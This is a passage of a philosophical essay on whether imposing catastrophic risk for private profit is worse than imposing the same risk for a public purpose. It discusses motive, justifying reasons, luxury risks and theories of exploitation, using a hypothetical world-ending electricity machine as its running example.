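# Private profit as an aggravating factor in imposing catastrophic risk

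## The same risk, imposed for profit or for a public purpose

To impose a risk on other people is to expose them to a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. Most such risks are small and local, such as those from driving a car through a town. A risk is catastrophic when it could harm very many people at once, or even kill everyone. Governments have imposed catastrophic risks, above all with nuclear weapons, and private companies may now be doing so too, for instance by building advanced AI. A company that takes such a gamble hopes to make money from it, while a public agency that takes the same gamble acts on behalf of a political community. The company may therefore seem to do something worse. If it does, private profit is an aggravating factor, meaning a feature that makes an existing wrong worse but is not what makes the act wrong.

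Two imagined cases involve a machine that generates cheap electricity and has a one-in-a-million chance, over its working life, of killing everyone on Earth. In the first, a company builds and runs the machine. In the second, a public agency builds and runs an identical one, with the same safety margins, output and electricity price. Does the company wrong people more than the agency does?

Hansson (2004) reports in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the levels usually proposed for when a lethal risk stops being a concern are one in 100,000 and one in a million, adding that people's acceptance of these levels does not make them acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all of some eight billion people amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths. That figure is also odd, because the machine will kill either nobody or everybody. Hansson argues that expected deaths are a good guide where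 many separate events even out, as road accidents do, but that some extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war, can never even out. It is therefore hard to say how bad the machine is, but this hardly matters for the comparison, since both machines score the same on whatever measure is right.

### Why a risk can wrong people who come to no harm

The machine will probably run for its whole life without harming anyone. If so, it is not obvious that anyone has been wronged, if wronging someone means giving that particular person a justified complaint. The legal philosopher Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, treats this question as prior to the whole law of negligence. Courts can ask whether a risk was unjustified only if imposing a risk needs a justification at all.

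Oberdiek argues that a risk can set back a person's autonomy even when it leaves their body, property and peace of mind untouched. Oberdiek draws on Joseph Raz's account, in which autonomy requires a variety of options to choose from. A hidden trap removes some of a walker's options even if the walker never treads on it or hears of it, and Oberdiek holds that a risk works in the same way. Someone whom a drunk driver narrowly misses can therefore have a complaint against the driver even if they felt nothing. Oberdiek concedes that not every risk reduces autonomy, since a trap in a remote forest takes no options from a person who lives and works in the city.

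The tort scholar Anthony Sebok, who reviewed the article on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, was not persuaded by the mechanism. Suppose someone points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at an unsuspecting diner and pulls the trigger, and it does not fire. The diner still has every option that was there before, so it is unclear how the diner's autonomy shrank. A comment beneath the review adds a second difficulty. A gun that will kill a man only if he stays in his chair closes one option, while a device that will kill him if he moves closes all the others. Yet if he means to stay in his chair, the gun seems the more serious wrong. Both critics still think there is some truth in Oberdiek's account. The electricity machine strengthens their objection, because it would kill people whatever they were doing, so it closes no particular option and nobody could avoid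 it by choosing differently.

Other philosophers go further and say that the risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari (2021) calls this the Harm View in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*. On one version, a risk lowers a person's well-being simply by frustrating a preference or setting back their interest in autonomy. But Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* that three recent attempts to establish the view fail, whether risk is understood as a matter of evidence or of objective fact.

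Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, explains why imposing a risk can be wrong, and does so without settling that dispute. Smith picks up a pistol, not knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so Jones was never in any danger. Smith still should not have done it, because Smith had every reason to think the pistol might go off. If Jones has a right that Smith not kill him, Smith cannot be free to gamble with Jones's life. Steigleder concludes that everyone has a right against exposure to relevant harm "without sufficient reasons". This fits the machine better than the image of the trap does, and it suggests how profit might matter. If the right depends on the operator's reasons, then those reasons bear on whether anyone is wronged, and enriching the owners may be a poorer reason than lighting the country. The difficulty is that both machines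 light the country, so both operators can give the better reason.

### Why nobody can forbid all risk

The qualification about reasons is unavoidable. Hansson points out that my right that you not kill me cannot include a right that you never raise my chance of dying, because then you could not drive a car in my town, and human society would be impossible. It is also hard to draw a line at some small probability. Robert Nozick observed that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no minimum size for harms, so it has no principled place to set a minimum for probabilities either. Requiring everyone's consent would give each resident a veto over each driver.

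Hansson therefore starts from a right that others can override, and asks when they may do so. He calls this the exemption problem, and tries a series of rules, revising them as they fail. A rule that permits any risk outweighed by a greater benefit fails because the benefit may go to someone else. A polluting factory can be good for Sweden and bad for the people who live beside it. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk is too strict, since it would rule out a stranger's driving, which puts me at risk without benefiting me. Hansson then allows exchanges, in which I accept the risk of your driving and you accept the risk of mine, and extends them to a whole social system in which people trade different risks and benefits. But such a system might still give the dangerous jobs to a lower class that ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. To prevent this,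 his final rule permits exposing someone to a risk only if the exposure belongs to a wider social arrangement for sharing risks, and that arrangement is both fair and good for the person exposed.

Standard risk analysis compares total benefits with total risks. The two machines produce the same power and pose the same danger, so it rates them equally. Hansson's rule depends on how the advantages are shared, so it can distinguish between them. But it doesn't necessarily favour the agency, because a foreigner who never buys the electricity and pays no tax in the agency's country gets nothing from either machine.

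### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

Hansson's later article on method, *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), proposes sorting the people concerned into three roles: the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person may hold two or all three roles, and the next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations. The roles for the two machines are as follows.

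| Role | The company's machine | The agency's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-exposed | Everyone, including the owners | Everyone, including the officials |
| Beneficiaries | Users of the power, and the owners, who keep the surplus | Users of the power, and one country's public, which receives the surplus |
| Decision-makers | Directors, who answer to the owners | Officials, who answer to a government |

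The top row is unusual because nobody can escape the machine's risk. The owner of a polluting factory can live upwind of it, and much of what seems unfair about the factory comes from that. The company's owners face the same one-in-a-million chance of death as everyone else, so the complaint cannot be that they keep out of danger. The remaining objections are that they take the risk for a larger prize than others get, and that the people who decide answer to them.

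The table also shows faults in the agency's case. The agency acts on behalf of one country's public but exposes all of humanity to the risk, and most people have no more say over the agency than over the company.

### Five things that "for profit" can mean

Two risks of equal probability and severity can still differ morally. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts throwing a brick down at a person with throwing a brick off a roof without checking whether anyone is below. A calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture the moral difference. Who causes a risk, with what intentions, and how the benefits are distributed can all matter as well. The example is only a partial parallel, since the company does not want to hit anyone, and it leaves open whether profit matters.

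"Profit" also covers several differences between a company and an agency, so the two machines are less well matched than they look.

The most familiar difference is motive, since the company runs the machine to make money and the agency runs it to supply power. But an official may run the agency's machine only to get a promotion, and a company's founder may care only about cheap light for the poor. Isolating the motive means keeping the company, its accounts and its permits fixed, and changing only what the founder wants.

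A different objection is that the company exploits the people it exposes, which means roughly that it takes unfair advantage of them for its own benefit. Exploitation is separate from motive, because a greedy person need not take advantage of anybody. It is also not obvious that the company uses the exposed people at all, since the machine would run just as well if most of them did not exist.

A separate question is whether it matters who keeps the gains. Suppose one company pays its surplus to its shareholders and another gives all of it to public hospitals, but the two are otherwise alike, with founders who are equally fond of money and equally careful.

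Public authority is a separate factor from profit. A company may have a licence from an elected legislature to run its machine, or it may switch the machine on without one. A charity that switches it on without asking anyone has neither profit nor public authority, so whatever is wrong with deciding for others without their authority is not unique to firms.

The last meaning is an incentive. An owner who keeps the gains of a gamble and would not have to pay for the worst outcome has a reason to run the machine harder or skimp on its safeguards. The original example excludes any such difference by assuming that the two machines are equally safe. That assumption helps us find out whether profit matters in itself, but not whether it makes things more dangerous, which is partly a question about how firms and agencies behave.

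Each of these needs its own test, because the company might be judged worse on one and no worse on the others. Someone who says it is wrong to gamble with the world for money may have any of them in mind.

### Three verdicts that are easy to confuse

"Worse" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the people exposed to the risk are wronged more, so that each has a stronger complaint. It can mean that the agent is a worse person, greedier or more callous. Or it can mean that the policy is worse, meaning that a country does better to put such machines in public hands.

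A bad motive, or a good reason to forbid an act, does not necessarily mean that the act wrongs people more. Suppose the agency's director secretly enjoys the thought of everyone dying but runs the machine exactly by the book. The director is a dreadful person, but it is unclear that a stranger on another continent has a stronger complaint than if the director were kind. Oberdiek, following T. M. Scanlon, separates the assessment of someone's reasoning from the assessment of the act, and the profit motive may well belong to the first. Similarly, perhaps allowing one company to run the machine would encourage ten more to build their own. That would be a strong reason to refuse permission, but it would not show that the first machine wrongs anyone more than the agency's does.

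Hansson's contrast between his rule and standard risk analysis marks part of this boundary. Standard analysis requires reasons to accept a risk as such, while his rule requires reasons to accept that a particular person, Ms Smith, bears it. Only the second kind of reason helps determine whether she is wronged, which is what the question about profit depends on.

### What a matched pair can and cannot show

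To test a feature alone, we build a matched pair, two imagined cases that differ only in that feature, and see whether the verdict changes. The best-known example is James Rachels's, from 1975. In both cases, a man sets out to drown his cousin. In one he does it, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other, so Rachels argued that the difference between killing and letting die cannot by itself make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

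Shelly Kagan named the flaw in such arguments in *The additive fallacy* (1988). *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) explains that they assume moral features add up, each contributing the same amount whatever else is present. Moral features often don't add up this way. On a view Brown draws from Kant, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Someone who studied happiness only among the virtuous would be wrong to assume that it also makes things better among the vicious.

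Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, borrows a more everyday case from John Horty. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but the two together may be a weaker reason, because the rain cools the runner. Suppose one ought to run when both are present or neither is, and not when only one is. Suppose also that each factor scores +1 if present and −1 if absent, that heat has weight *w*₁ and rain has weight *w*₂, and that the verdict is "run" when the weighted sum is zero or more. Heat without rain must then give *w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0, and rain without heat must give *w*₂ − *w*₁ < 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no choice of weights can produce the right verdicts.

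Keeling notes that a defender of adding can say the real reason is something underlying heat and rain, presumably discomfort. Brown thinks the trouble comes from counting overlapping features twice, and suggests that "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name, since a more careful form of addition leaves room for the Kantian view. Neither reply justifies generalizing from one pair of cases to all others. Even if private gain matters only through some deeper unfairness, it might be unfair in one setting and harmless in another.

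If people's complaints against a company licensed by the legislature seem the same whether it pays out its surplus or gives it to hospitals, it doesn't follow that keeping the gains never matters. It might matter a great deal when a company has no licence and has simply decided to gamble with everyone's life for its own enrichment. Finding a difference between two matched cases proves that the feature counts in at least that setting, but finding none rules out very little. If each of the five features is either present or absent, there are 32 possible machines and 16 matched pairs for each feature. Some of these machines are hard to imagine, since an owner who gives away every gain has little incentive to cut corners. But a feature that seems to make no difference in one setting deserves a test in another, and for private gain the obvious one is a company that nobody authorised.

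## Whether the motive of profit changes the wrong

The plainest complaint against the company is that it endangers everyone for money. Set out as an argument, the complaint runs:

1. The same act can wrong a person more when someone does it for a worse reason.
2. Profit is a worse reason than the public good for endangering people.
3. So someone who endangers people for profit wrongs them more than someone who endangers them for the public good.

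To test whether the profit motive changes the wrong, we need to compare two founders whose companies run the electricity machine and differ only in the founder's motive. One founder wants to get rich, and the other wants poor households to have cheap power.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the two premises. Premise 1 is only that a worse reason *can* aggravate a wrong. It may do so when one person insults another but not when someone runs a dangerous machine, so a defender of the argument has to show that a worse reason aggravates the wrong of imposing catastrophic risk.

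### Reasons for acting and the wrongness of the act

John Stuart Mill thought that motives have no bearing on whether an act is right. Someone who saves a drowning person does right, he wrote, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* that this tyrant does something different from an ordinary rescuer, because the rescue is only the first step of an atrocious act. Mill distinguished intention, which is what the agent wills to do, from motive, which is the feeling that makes him will it. He held that the morality of the act depends entirely on the intention, while the motive affects what we think of the person. Our two founders both intend to run the machine and sell the power, so on Mill's view they differ only in character.

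The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) denied in *Self-Defense* that even intention affects what a person may do. She imagines a pilot who is ordered to bomb a town where a munitions factory stands near a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to reply that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children, as though he could settle the question by examining his own intentions. She also imagines Alfred, who wants his wife dead and buys what he takes to be poison, but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks Alfred may give it to her, since she needs it to live, although he will be gravely at fault if he does. If the machine is worth its risk, the greedy founder is a milder case of the same kind, since he supplies what people need but for a poor reason.

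McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, answers that nobody who thinks intentions matter expects people to consult them like this. A conscientious pilot usually forms an intention only after deciding what he may do. But a pilot who already means to kill the children to spread terror can ask whether he may act for *that* reason, and McMahan thinks he may not. The legal philosopher Alec Walen, objecting to a related step in Thomson's argument about euthanasia, argues that it may be right to encourage an act whatever the agent's intention, yet wrong for the agent to do it with certain intentions. So a regulator could properly ignore the founder's motives when issuing a licence, and the founder could still do wrong by using the licence for a bad reason.

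In a passage that McMahan quotes, Frances Kamm asks whether the victims of a bombing have a right that the pilot not act unless he acts for a good reason. She believes they have no such right, because nothing about how the bombing affects them gives them grounds to object to his intention.

In McMahan's counterexample, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and you could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. That injury is serious enough that you may let him die. You then realise that his organs could save several other people, and that the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the innocent man in the head, breaking your bones anyway. He is no worse off than if you had stood by, but you seem to have violated his right not to be killed. If so, some facts about the agent matter to a victim's rights even when they do not affect what the victim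 suffers. The example supports the argument from motive less than it may appear to, because shooting a man and letting him die are different acts, whereas the two founders do the same thing.

T. M. Scanlon gives the most developed explanation of why motives seem to matter. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argues that whether an act is permissible rarely depends on the agent's reasons. Scanlon thinks people confuse the question of whether an agent may do something with the question of whether the agent decided well, a distinction Lillehammer sets out in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010). If I break a promise for selfish reasons, the act is wrong because of the promise, and my selfishness is a fault in how I decided. Scanlon calls the significance of acting for a particular reason the "meaning" of the act. In one of his examples, a Mafioso pays for a restaurant meal one evening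 merely because he feels like showing off. The owner has received everything the Mafioso owed him, even though the payment expressed no respect for him.

Scanlon allows intentions to matter indirectly. They can help us predict what someone will do next. A greedy founder might be more likely to neglect the machine, though the example rules that out by fixing the safety margins. Intentions also matter when a person fakes them. Someone who pretends to care about a rich relative's health to benefit from the will takes advantage of a false belief. A greedy founder who wins the public's tolerance by pretending to love the poor would do the same on a larger scale, and would wrong people in a way that an openly greedy founder does not. But the added wrong is the deception, which an ambitious official could also commit.

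All of this concerns whether an act is permissible, but premise 1 is about how badly an act wrongs someone. If the machine is not worth its risk, both founders act wrongly, and Thomson's thesis allows that the greedy one wrongs people more. Scanlon could say that the people exposed to the risk have more reason to blame the greedy founder. But blame in his sense responds to what an act reveals about a person's attitudes, so the additional blame may reflect a judgment of the founder rather than a greater wrong to those people. The argument needs cases in which acting for a bad reason strengthens the victims' complaint.

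### Insult and betrayal

In discrimination, the motive seems to be part of what makes the act wrong. Lillehammer imagines an official who asks to see your papers. The demand may be fine in principle, but if the official makes it only to enjoy a display of power, you can reasonably think it wrong partly for that reason. Or suppose I tell your friends, truthfully and in your presence, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in the first round, purely to humiliate you. Scanlon would look for a deeper explanation of the wrong, such as a rule against exploiting other people's vulnerability. Lillehammer finds this unnecessary, because the aim of humiliating you is part of what the act is, and nobody who understood the act would ask for a further account of why it was wrong.

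Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, considers a person who writes a negative evaluation of a colleague while knowing too little about the colleague's work. Simons thinks this reckless act is more culpable if another colleague paid for the review, even if the reviewer believes every word.

These are good examples for premise 1, but they have little in common with the case of the machine. The person who humiliates you acts on an attitude towards you in particular. The bribed reviewer sells a judgement that the colleague could expect to be made on the merits. The greedy founder has no attitude towards most of the eight billion people exposed, and has accepted no position of trust towards them. Betrayal better describes a public agency official who approves the machine for a bribe, because that official sells a decision the public entrusted to them.

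### Why a contract killer is a poor model for a reckless factory

Another way to support premise 1 starts from the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Quinn (1989) reworked this distinction between means and side effects in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something to further a purpose. In indirect agency, the agent harms them without using them in this way. Direct agency is harder to justify because it carries an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

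McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that Quinn holds that intention creates no wrong by itself and only magnifies the wrongness of an act that already violates a right. Intention is then an aggravating factor in the strict sense, which is what the argument from motive needs the desire for profit to be. A contract killer is a clear example, and one might be tempted to see the company as one who targets eight billion people.

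Thomson asks what would happen if the victim miraculously vanished just before the act, and her question can be used to test the comparison. A contract killer whose target vanished could not earn the fee, because the fee is for the death. If everyone living around a reckless factory vanished, the factory would go on making its goods, and the owner might save the cost of the filters. The machine, like the factory, would make money whether or not anybody died, so Quinn's magnifier does not apply to it, however much the founder loves money.

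McMahan compares two cases. In the first, you ask your wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up your car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of lightning, and lightning kills him. In the second, you stand to inherit his fortune and send him out hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does. McMahan writes that the difference in intention seems entirely to transform the morality of the action. He uses the cases against Quinn, arguing that asking an uncle to close the windows violates no right, so the second case contains no existing wrong for the intention to magnify.

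The second case does not support the argument from motive, even though the nephew acts for money. His act is so bad because he wants his uncle to die, and his greed matters only because it gives him a reason to want this. If he instead sent his uncle out because wet seats would lower the price he could get for the car, he would still be acting for money, but the case would be as innocent as the first.

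The factory still does harm, even if its owner doesn't use the people he poisons. Thomson doubts that using people is always worse than ignoring them. In her example, a subway train is coming towards you, and you could save yourself by dragging another workman out of an alcove into its path, by crushing him as you force your way into the alcove, or by shoving him in front of the train to stop it. You need him only in the third case, but Thomson thinks all three are equally bad. Someone who disregards others behaves as if they weren't there, which is surely no less disrespectful than using them. Relying on the feeling that the factory owner poisoned people "deliberately" would also be a mistake, because Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are quicker to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it.

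### Whether profit is a worse reason for endangering people

Premise 2 is less secure than it sounds. Bakers and surgeons work for money, and their customers and patients have no complaint about that. A surgeon who cared only about the fee but operated superbly would still be a good surgeon, though a cold person. However, the customers and patients agreed to these dealings and the strangers exposed to the machine did not, which is an important difference.

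Suppose a baker drives a van carefully through a town to sell bread, and a volunteer drives an identical van with equal care to take bread to a food bank. Each exposes the same pedestrians to the same small chance of death without asking them. It is hard to believe that a pedestrian has a stronger complaint against the baker. Someone who thinks the profit motive makes the wrong worse might reply that the risk is too small to bring out the difference. But if both vans had such bad brakes that neither should be on the road, the pedestrian's complaint against either driver would be about the brakes, not the reason for the trip.

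Public officials can have bad motives too. An official may push the machine through to win an election or to have a power station named after them. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of Scanlon's book, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who does what morality demands by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does it solely for good publicity. Wanting glory seems no better than wanting money as a reason to endanger strangers. Premise 2 gets some of its appeal from comparing a businessman's private motive with an agency's official aim, whereas a comparison of motives would pair the founder who wants money with the official who wants glory.

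The bad thing about some profit-seekers seems to be that they don't care about the danger. Simons calls this culpable indifference, meaning a lack of proper concern for other people's rights and interests. It differs from wanting profit, since a person can want money badly and still refuse to endanger anyone for it. In Simons's example, a manufacturer that thoroughly analyses a product's risks and wrongly judges them acceptable is less culpable than one that skips the research to rush the product to market, though both presumably hope to make money.

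Simons takes an example from the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein. One arsonist burns down her house to kill the person asleep in it and collect on his life insurance. Another burns down her house to collect on the building, knowing that the person asleep inside will certainly die and that the house would be empty if she waited an hour. Many people judge the second arsonist worse, although the death is only a side effect of her plan, because she would rather kill than wait an hour. Simons adds a variant in which the fire must start at once or the plan fails, and this arsonist is less culpable than the one who could have waited. All three arsonists are motivated by greed, so greed cannot explain the differences.

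A defender of the argument can point out that Simons also lists pecuniary gain among the especially culpable motives that bear on whether a reckless killing shows extreme indifference to life. But Simons holds that an attitude should affect punishment only if it influenced what the person did, so a reckless driver who hoped a pedestrian would die, but drove no differently because of it, deserves no heavier sentence. Simons adds that in private life we may rightly blame people for vicious attitudes alone, but this is again a judgment of the person. Even if the greedy founder is indifferent, the machine is exactly as safe as the kind founder's.

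### Motivating reasons and justifying reasons

A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, while a justifying reason is one that really counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moves them. The greedy founder is motivated by money but also has a justifying reason, because the machine lights the country and the founder knows it.

Alexander and Ferzan (2009) argue that a person's culpability depends on the risks they believe they are imposing and their reasons for doing so. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, quotes their model jury instruction, under which jurors weigh both the reasons that moved the person and any justifying reasons the person knew of. In one of Alexander and Ferzan's examples, Frankie drives carefully to the house of someone she means to murder. Even careful driving creates some risk, and because the trip benefits only Frankie, they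 conclude that it is reckless. Simons agrees, but adds that if Frankie were also dropping a friend at a shop on the way, that small benefit would probably justify the drive, even though her murderous purpose would be the same.

Simons also adapts a textbook case in which a man gives a plane ticket to an aunt he hates, hoping that the plane will crash. In Simons's version, a wealthy eccentric gives away thousands of tickets, hoping that some of the recipients will die, though the planes are no more dangerous than any others. Simons thinks that imposing this risk may well be justifiable, since every recipient expects to gain from the flight. If a man who hopes for people's deaths may not have wronged them, a founder who only hopes to make money from them has surely not wronged them by that hope alone.

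In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon argues that killing one person to give his organs to five others is wrong because the benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing, not because of the surgeon's intention. The corresponding charge against the company would be that the benefit does not justify the danger, and this charge depends on what the company can say to justify the danger to the people exposed to it.

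Let *R* be the strength of the case against the risk, *B* the benefit of the electricity, and *G* the owners' gain. If *B* is at least as great as *R*, the electricity justifies the risk on its own. If *B* + *G* is less than *R*, running the machine is wrong even when the owners' gain counts in full. The owners' gain can decide the matter only when *B* < *R* ≤ *B* + *G*. The people exposed would then have to accept a danger that only somebody else's enrichment makes worthwhile, and they seem entitled to refuse. The owners' welfare counts for something, because they are people too, but it is a weak reason to give a stranger whose life is at stake. Steigleder's right against exposure to harm without sufficient reasons is the basis for the stranger's refusal.

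Premise 2 of the original argument is plausible if "reason" means a justifying reason, because the owners' enrichment is a poor justification for endangering others. But the cases that supported premise 1, such as insult and bribery, concern motivating reasons. If both premises are about justifying reasons, the argument no longer separates the two founders, because their machines and accounts are identical and so their justifications are too. It could still be used to condemn a company whose machine yields little besides profit, but it would apply equally to the kind founder of such a company.

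### Luxury risks

The purpose of a harmful act does seem to matter in the well-known case of greenhouse gas emissions. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions. In a later talk, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *PTRG 13 Oct 2017* (2017), he defined subsistence emissions as those necessary to secure the basic right to subsistence, and luxury emissions as those that exceed a minimally adequate level. He holds that it is unacceptable to ask the poor to give up subsistence emissions so that the affluent can keep luxury ones. The New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2008) illustrates the contrast with an African farmer feeding his family and an American dermatologist flying to Las Vegas for the weekend. Their emissions may be equal in quantity without being morally equivalent.

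Vance notes that if joyriding is wrong because its carbon dioxide harms people, then breathing and cooking harm people in the same way. Yet most people think only the joyride is wrong. A tonne of gas does the same damage whoever emits it, so something else must make the difference, and the purpose of the emission is the obvious candidate.

Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions depends on the needs that the emissions serve, not on the emitter's motives. A merchant who sells cooking fuel to poor families purely for profit makes subsistence emissions possible, while a state airline that flies holidaymakers to Las Vegas produces luxury emissions, however public-spirited its managers are. If "purpose" means the interest that a risk serves, then purpose matters, and a company can have a better purpose than a public agency. Electricity for hospitals is close to a matter of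 subsistence even when a greedy founder sells it, whereas a public agency that runs the machine to light up monuments imposes a luxury risk.

The distinction is coarse, however. Under the classic definition, as Corvino gives it, every emission beyond what people need for survival or a minimum standard of living is a luxury, which would put most of a rich country's electricity in the same class as a private jet. Shue was also arguing about how to share the costs of cutting emissions, not about whether one emitter wrongs one victim. Still, the idea applies to a single risk, because the less urgent the interest the risk serves, the weaker the reason the operator can give the people exposed to it.

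Whether a risk serves an urgent need also depends on the alternatives. Shue's distinction originally protected people too poor to afford anything but fossil fuels, and *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* notes that other energy can now be made just as affordable. Once people can cook without emissions, their need to cook no longer justifies emissions in the same way. Suppose, likewise, that wind farms could supply the machine's electricity to the same households at the same price, but at a higher cost to the company. The households would have light either way, so the only benefit of running the machine, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, would be the money it saved the owners. The kind founder, despite her goodwill towards poor households, would then have nothing better to offer the people exposed to the risk than the greedy founder has.

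## Whether the exposed are exploited

A founder's greed seems to add little to the wrong of running the machine, but even a kind founder's company might exploit the people it endangers. If it does and the public agency does not, those people may have a stronger complaint against the company than against the agency.

In the standard example of exploitation, nobody imposes any danger. A hiker is lost in the desert without water, and a stranger with a spare bottle sells it to her for $1,000. She would have died without it, so the deal leaves her far better off, yet the seller still seems to have wronged her.

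### Gain and unfairness

Exploitation is wrong only when it takes unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of chess players, who exploit weaknesses in each other's defence without wronging anybody.

On most accounts, the exploiter must gain something from the victim. An employer who refuses to hire someone because of their race wrongs that person but gains nothing from them, and so does not exploit them. The encyclopedia leaves open whether a sweatshop owner exploits the workers if their product turns out to be worthless, and Ehring, in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, disputes that the exploiter has to benefit objectively. This dispute does not affect the company, since it makes money from its machine. The more important question is whether it makes that money *from* the people it endangers.

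The unfairness is harder to explain. The water-seller's share of the value that the sale creates doesn't seem to explain it, because the hiker may get far more. If she values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the seller, the sale creates about $1 million of value, and she gets 99.9 per cent of it. If taking the larger share were exploitation, she would be exploiting the seller.

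Philosophers have written less about harmful exploitation, such as slavery, because force and injury already explain why it is wrong. Most theories therefore concentrate on deals like the hiker's, which leave the victim better off than no deal would. These theories don't easily apply to people whom a company puts at risk of death without giving them any benefit.

### Five accounts of the water-seller's wrong

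Alan Wertheimer holds that a price is fair if an informed buyer and seller would agree to it when neither is under special pressure. Sellers competing for the hiker's custom would charge something near the usual price of water, so charging her $1,000 takes unfair advantage of her. John Locke made a similar judgment in 1661 about charging the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* adds that a doctor who offers life-saving surgery for a reasonable fee exploits nobody, although the patient has no real choice. Wertheimer's account handles monopolies well, but some kinds of pressure on a buyer do not make a sale unfair, as when people pay more for a sandwich because they forgot their lunch.

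Hillel Steiner traces exploitation to an earlier violation of rights. Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, describes Steiner's example of an auction with two interested buyers. One would have bid more but cannot, because somebody's rights were violated earlier. For example, a thief may have emptied his bank account. The other buyer gets the goods cheaply and thereby exploits the seller, who receives less than she would have without the theft. The successful buyer did not commit the theft and may not know about it. Steiner (2018), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that exploitation need not be intentional, because it is a form of injustice. This account fits best when workers accept low pay because someone has unjustly taken away their other ways of earning a living. It is harder to apply to a hiker who got lost through her own poor planning, since nobody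 had wronged her before the seller turned up.

Robert Goodin argues that we have a duty to protect vulnerable people, however they came to be in trouble, and that we exploit them if we press our advantage instead. On this view, overcharging a careless hiker for water is as clear a case of exploitation as any other, and so is taking advantage of a worker whom an ordinary recession has made desperate. But such a duty may encourage carelessness. If every passer-by had to sell water cheaply, hikers might carry less of it, and would in effect be taking advantage of passers-by.

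Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, defines exploitation as using another person's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit from them. He considers it a form of domination, which roughly means taking advantage of power over someone in a way that disrespects them. In one of his examples, people are stuck at different depths in a pit, and mudslides threaten the deepest most. Their danger does not depend on one another unless someone higher up has a rope and could easily help the others climb, in which case the danger to those below depends on that person's will. On this account, exploitation does not have to be unfair or intentional. A buyer who mistakes a hungry man for an eccentric millionaire, and gets his one valuable coat for very little, exploits him without knowing it.

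Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, replies that a rescuer who charges a fair price for pulling someone out of a pit does not seem to exploit them, so unfairness must be part of the wrong. But unfairness is too common to be all of it. A bus ticket costs the same whether the passenger is desperate to travel or hardly cares, so most journeys probably give one side more than its fair share, and nobody knows which side. Ferguson adds a condition about awareness: exploiters gain unfairly from someone and either believe that the gain wrongs that person or are at fault for not realising it. This deals well with a firm that opens a shop in a poor region purely for strategic reasons, foreseeing that it will underpay the staff, because the firm is to blame for the underpayment even though it is only a side effect. Ferguson regards the failure to respond to a reason to take less as a further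 wrong on top of the unfairness. That comes close to an aggravating factor, although the aggravating feature is knowingly gaining too much rather than wanting to gain.

Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, tested how people use the word. About 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public read short stories about buying and selling mugs, and rated each from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100 (maximally exploitative). Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. This pattern in people's judgements favours accounts of exploitation that combine unfairness with power. Ratings also rose when the power came from an earlier injustice, while disrespectful attitudes mattered much less. But the stories were all about trades, so the survey does not show what people would say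 about someone who has no dealings with the firm that endangers them.

### A villager, a customer and a bystander

Suppose a fertiliser plant has a small chance of releasing a gas cloud that would kill everyone within fifty miles. The firm pays each person in a poor village $50 a year to let it build beside them. A customer in a town twenty miles away buys the fertiliser for her garden. Her neighbour, the bystander, has no dealings with the firm. The villager, the customer and the bystander face the same chance of being killed by the gas. Does the firm exploit them?

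| Account | Villager | Customer | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price | Yes, if an informed person under no pressure would demand more than $50 | Only if the fertiliser costs too much | No, because there is no price to assess |
| Prior injustice | Yes, if an earlier wrong lowered the payment | Only if an earlier wrong raised the price | No, because there is no exchange |
| Duty to protect the vulnerable | Yes, if the firm uses the village's poverty to pay less | Only if she has nowhere else to buy and the firm uses this against her | Perhaps, because she needs protection, but the firm may gain nothing from her |
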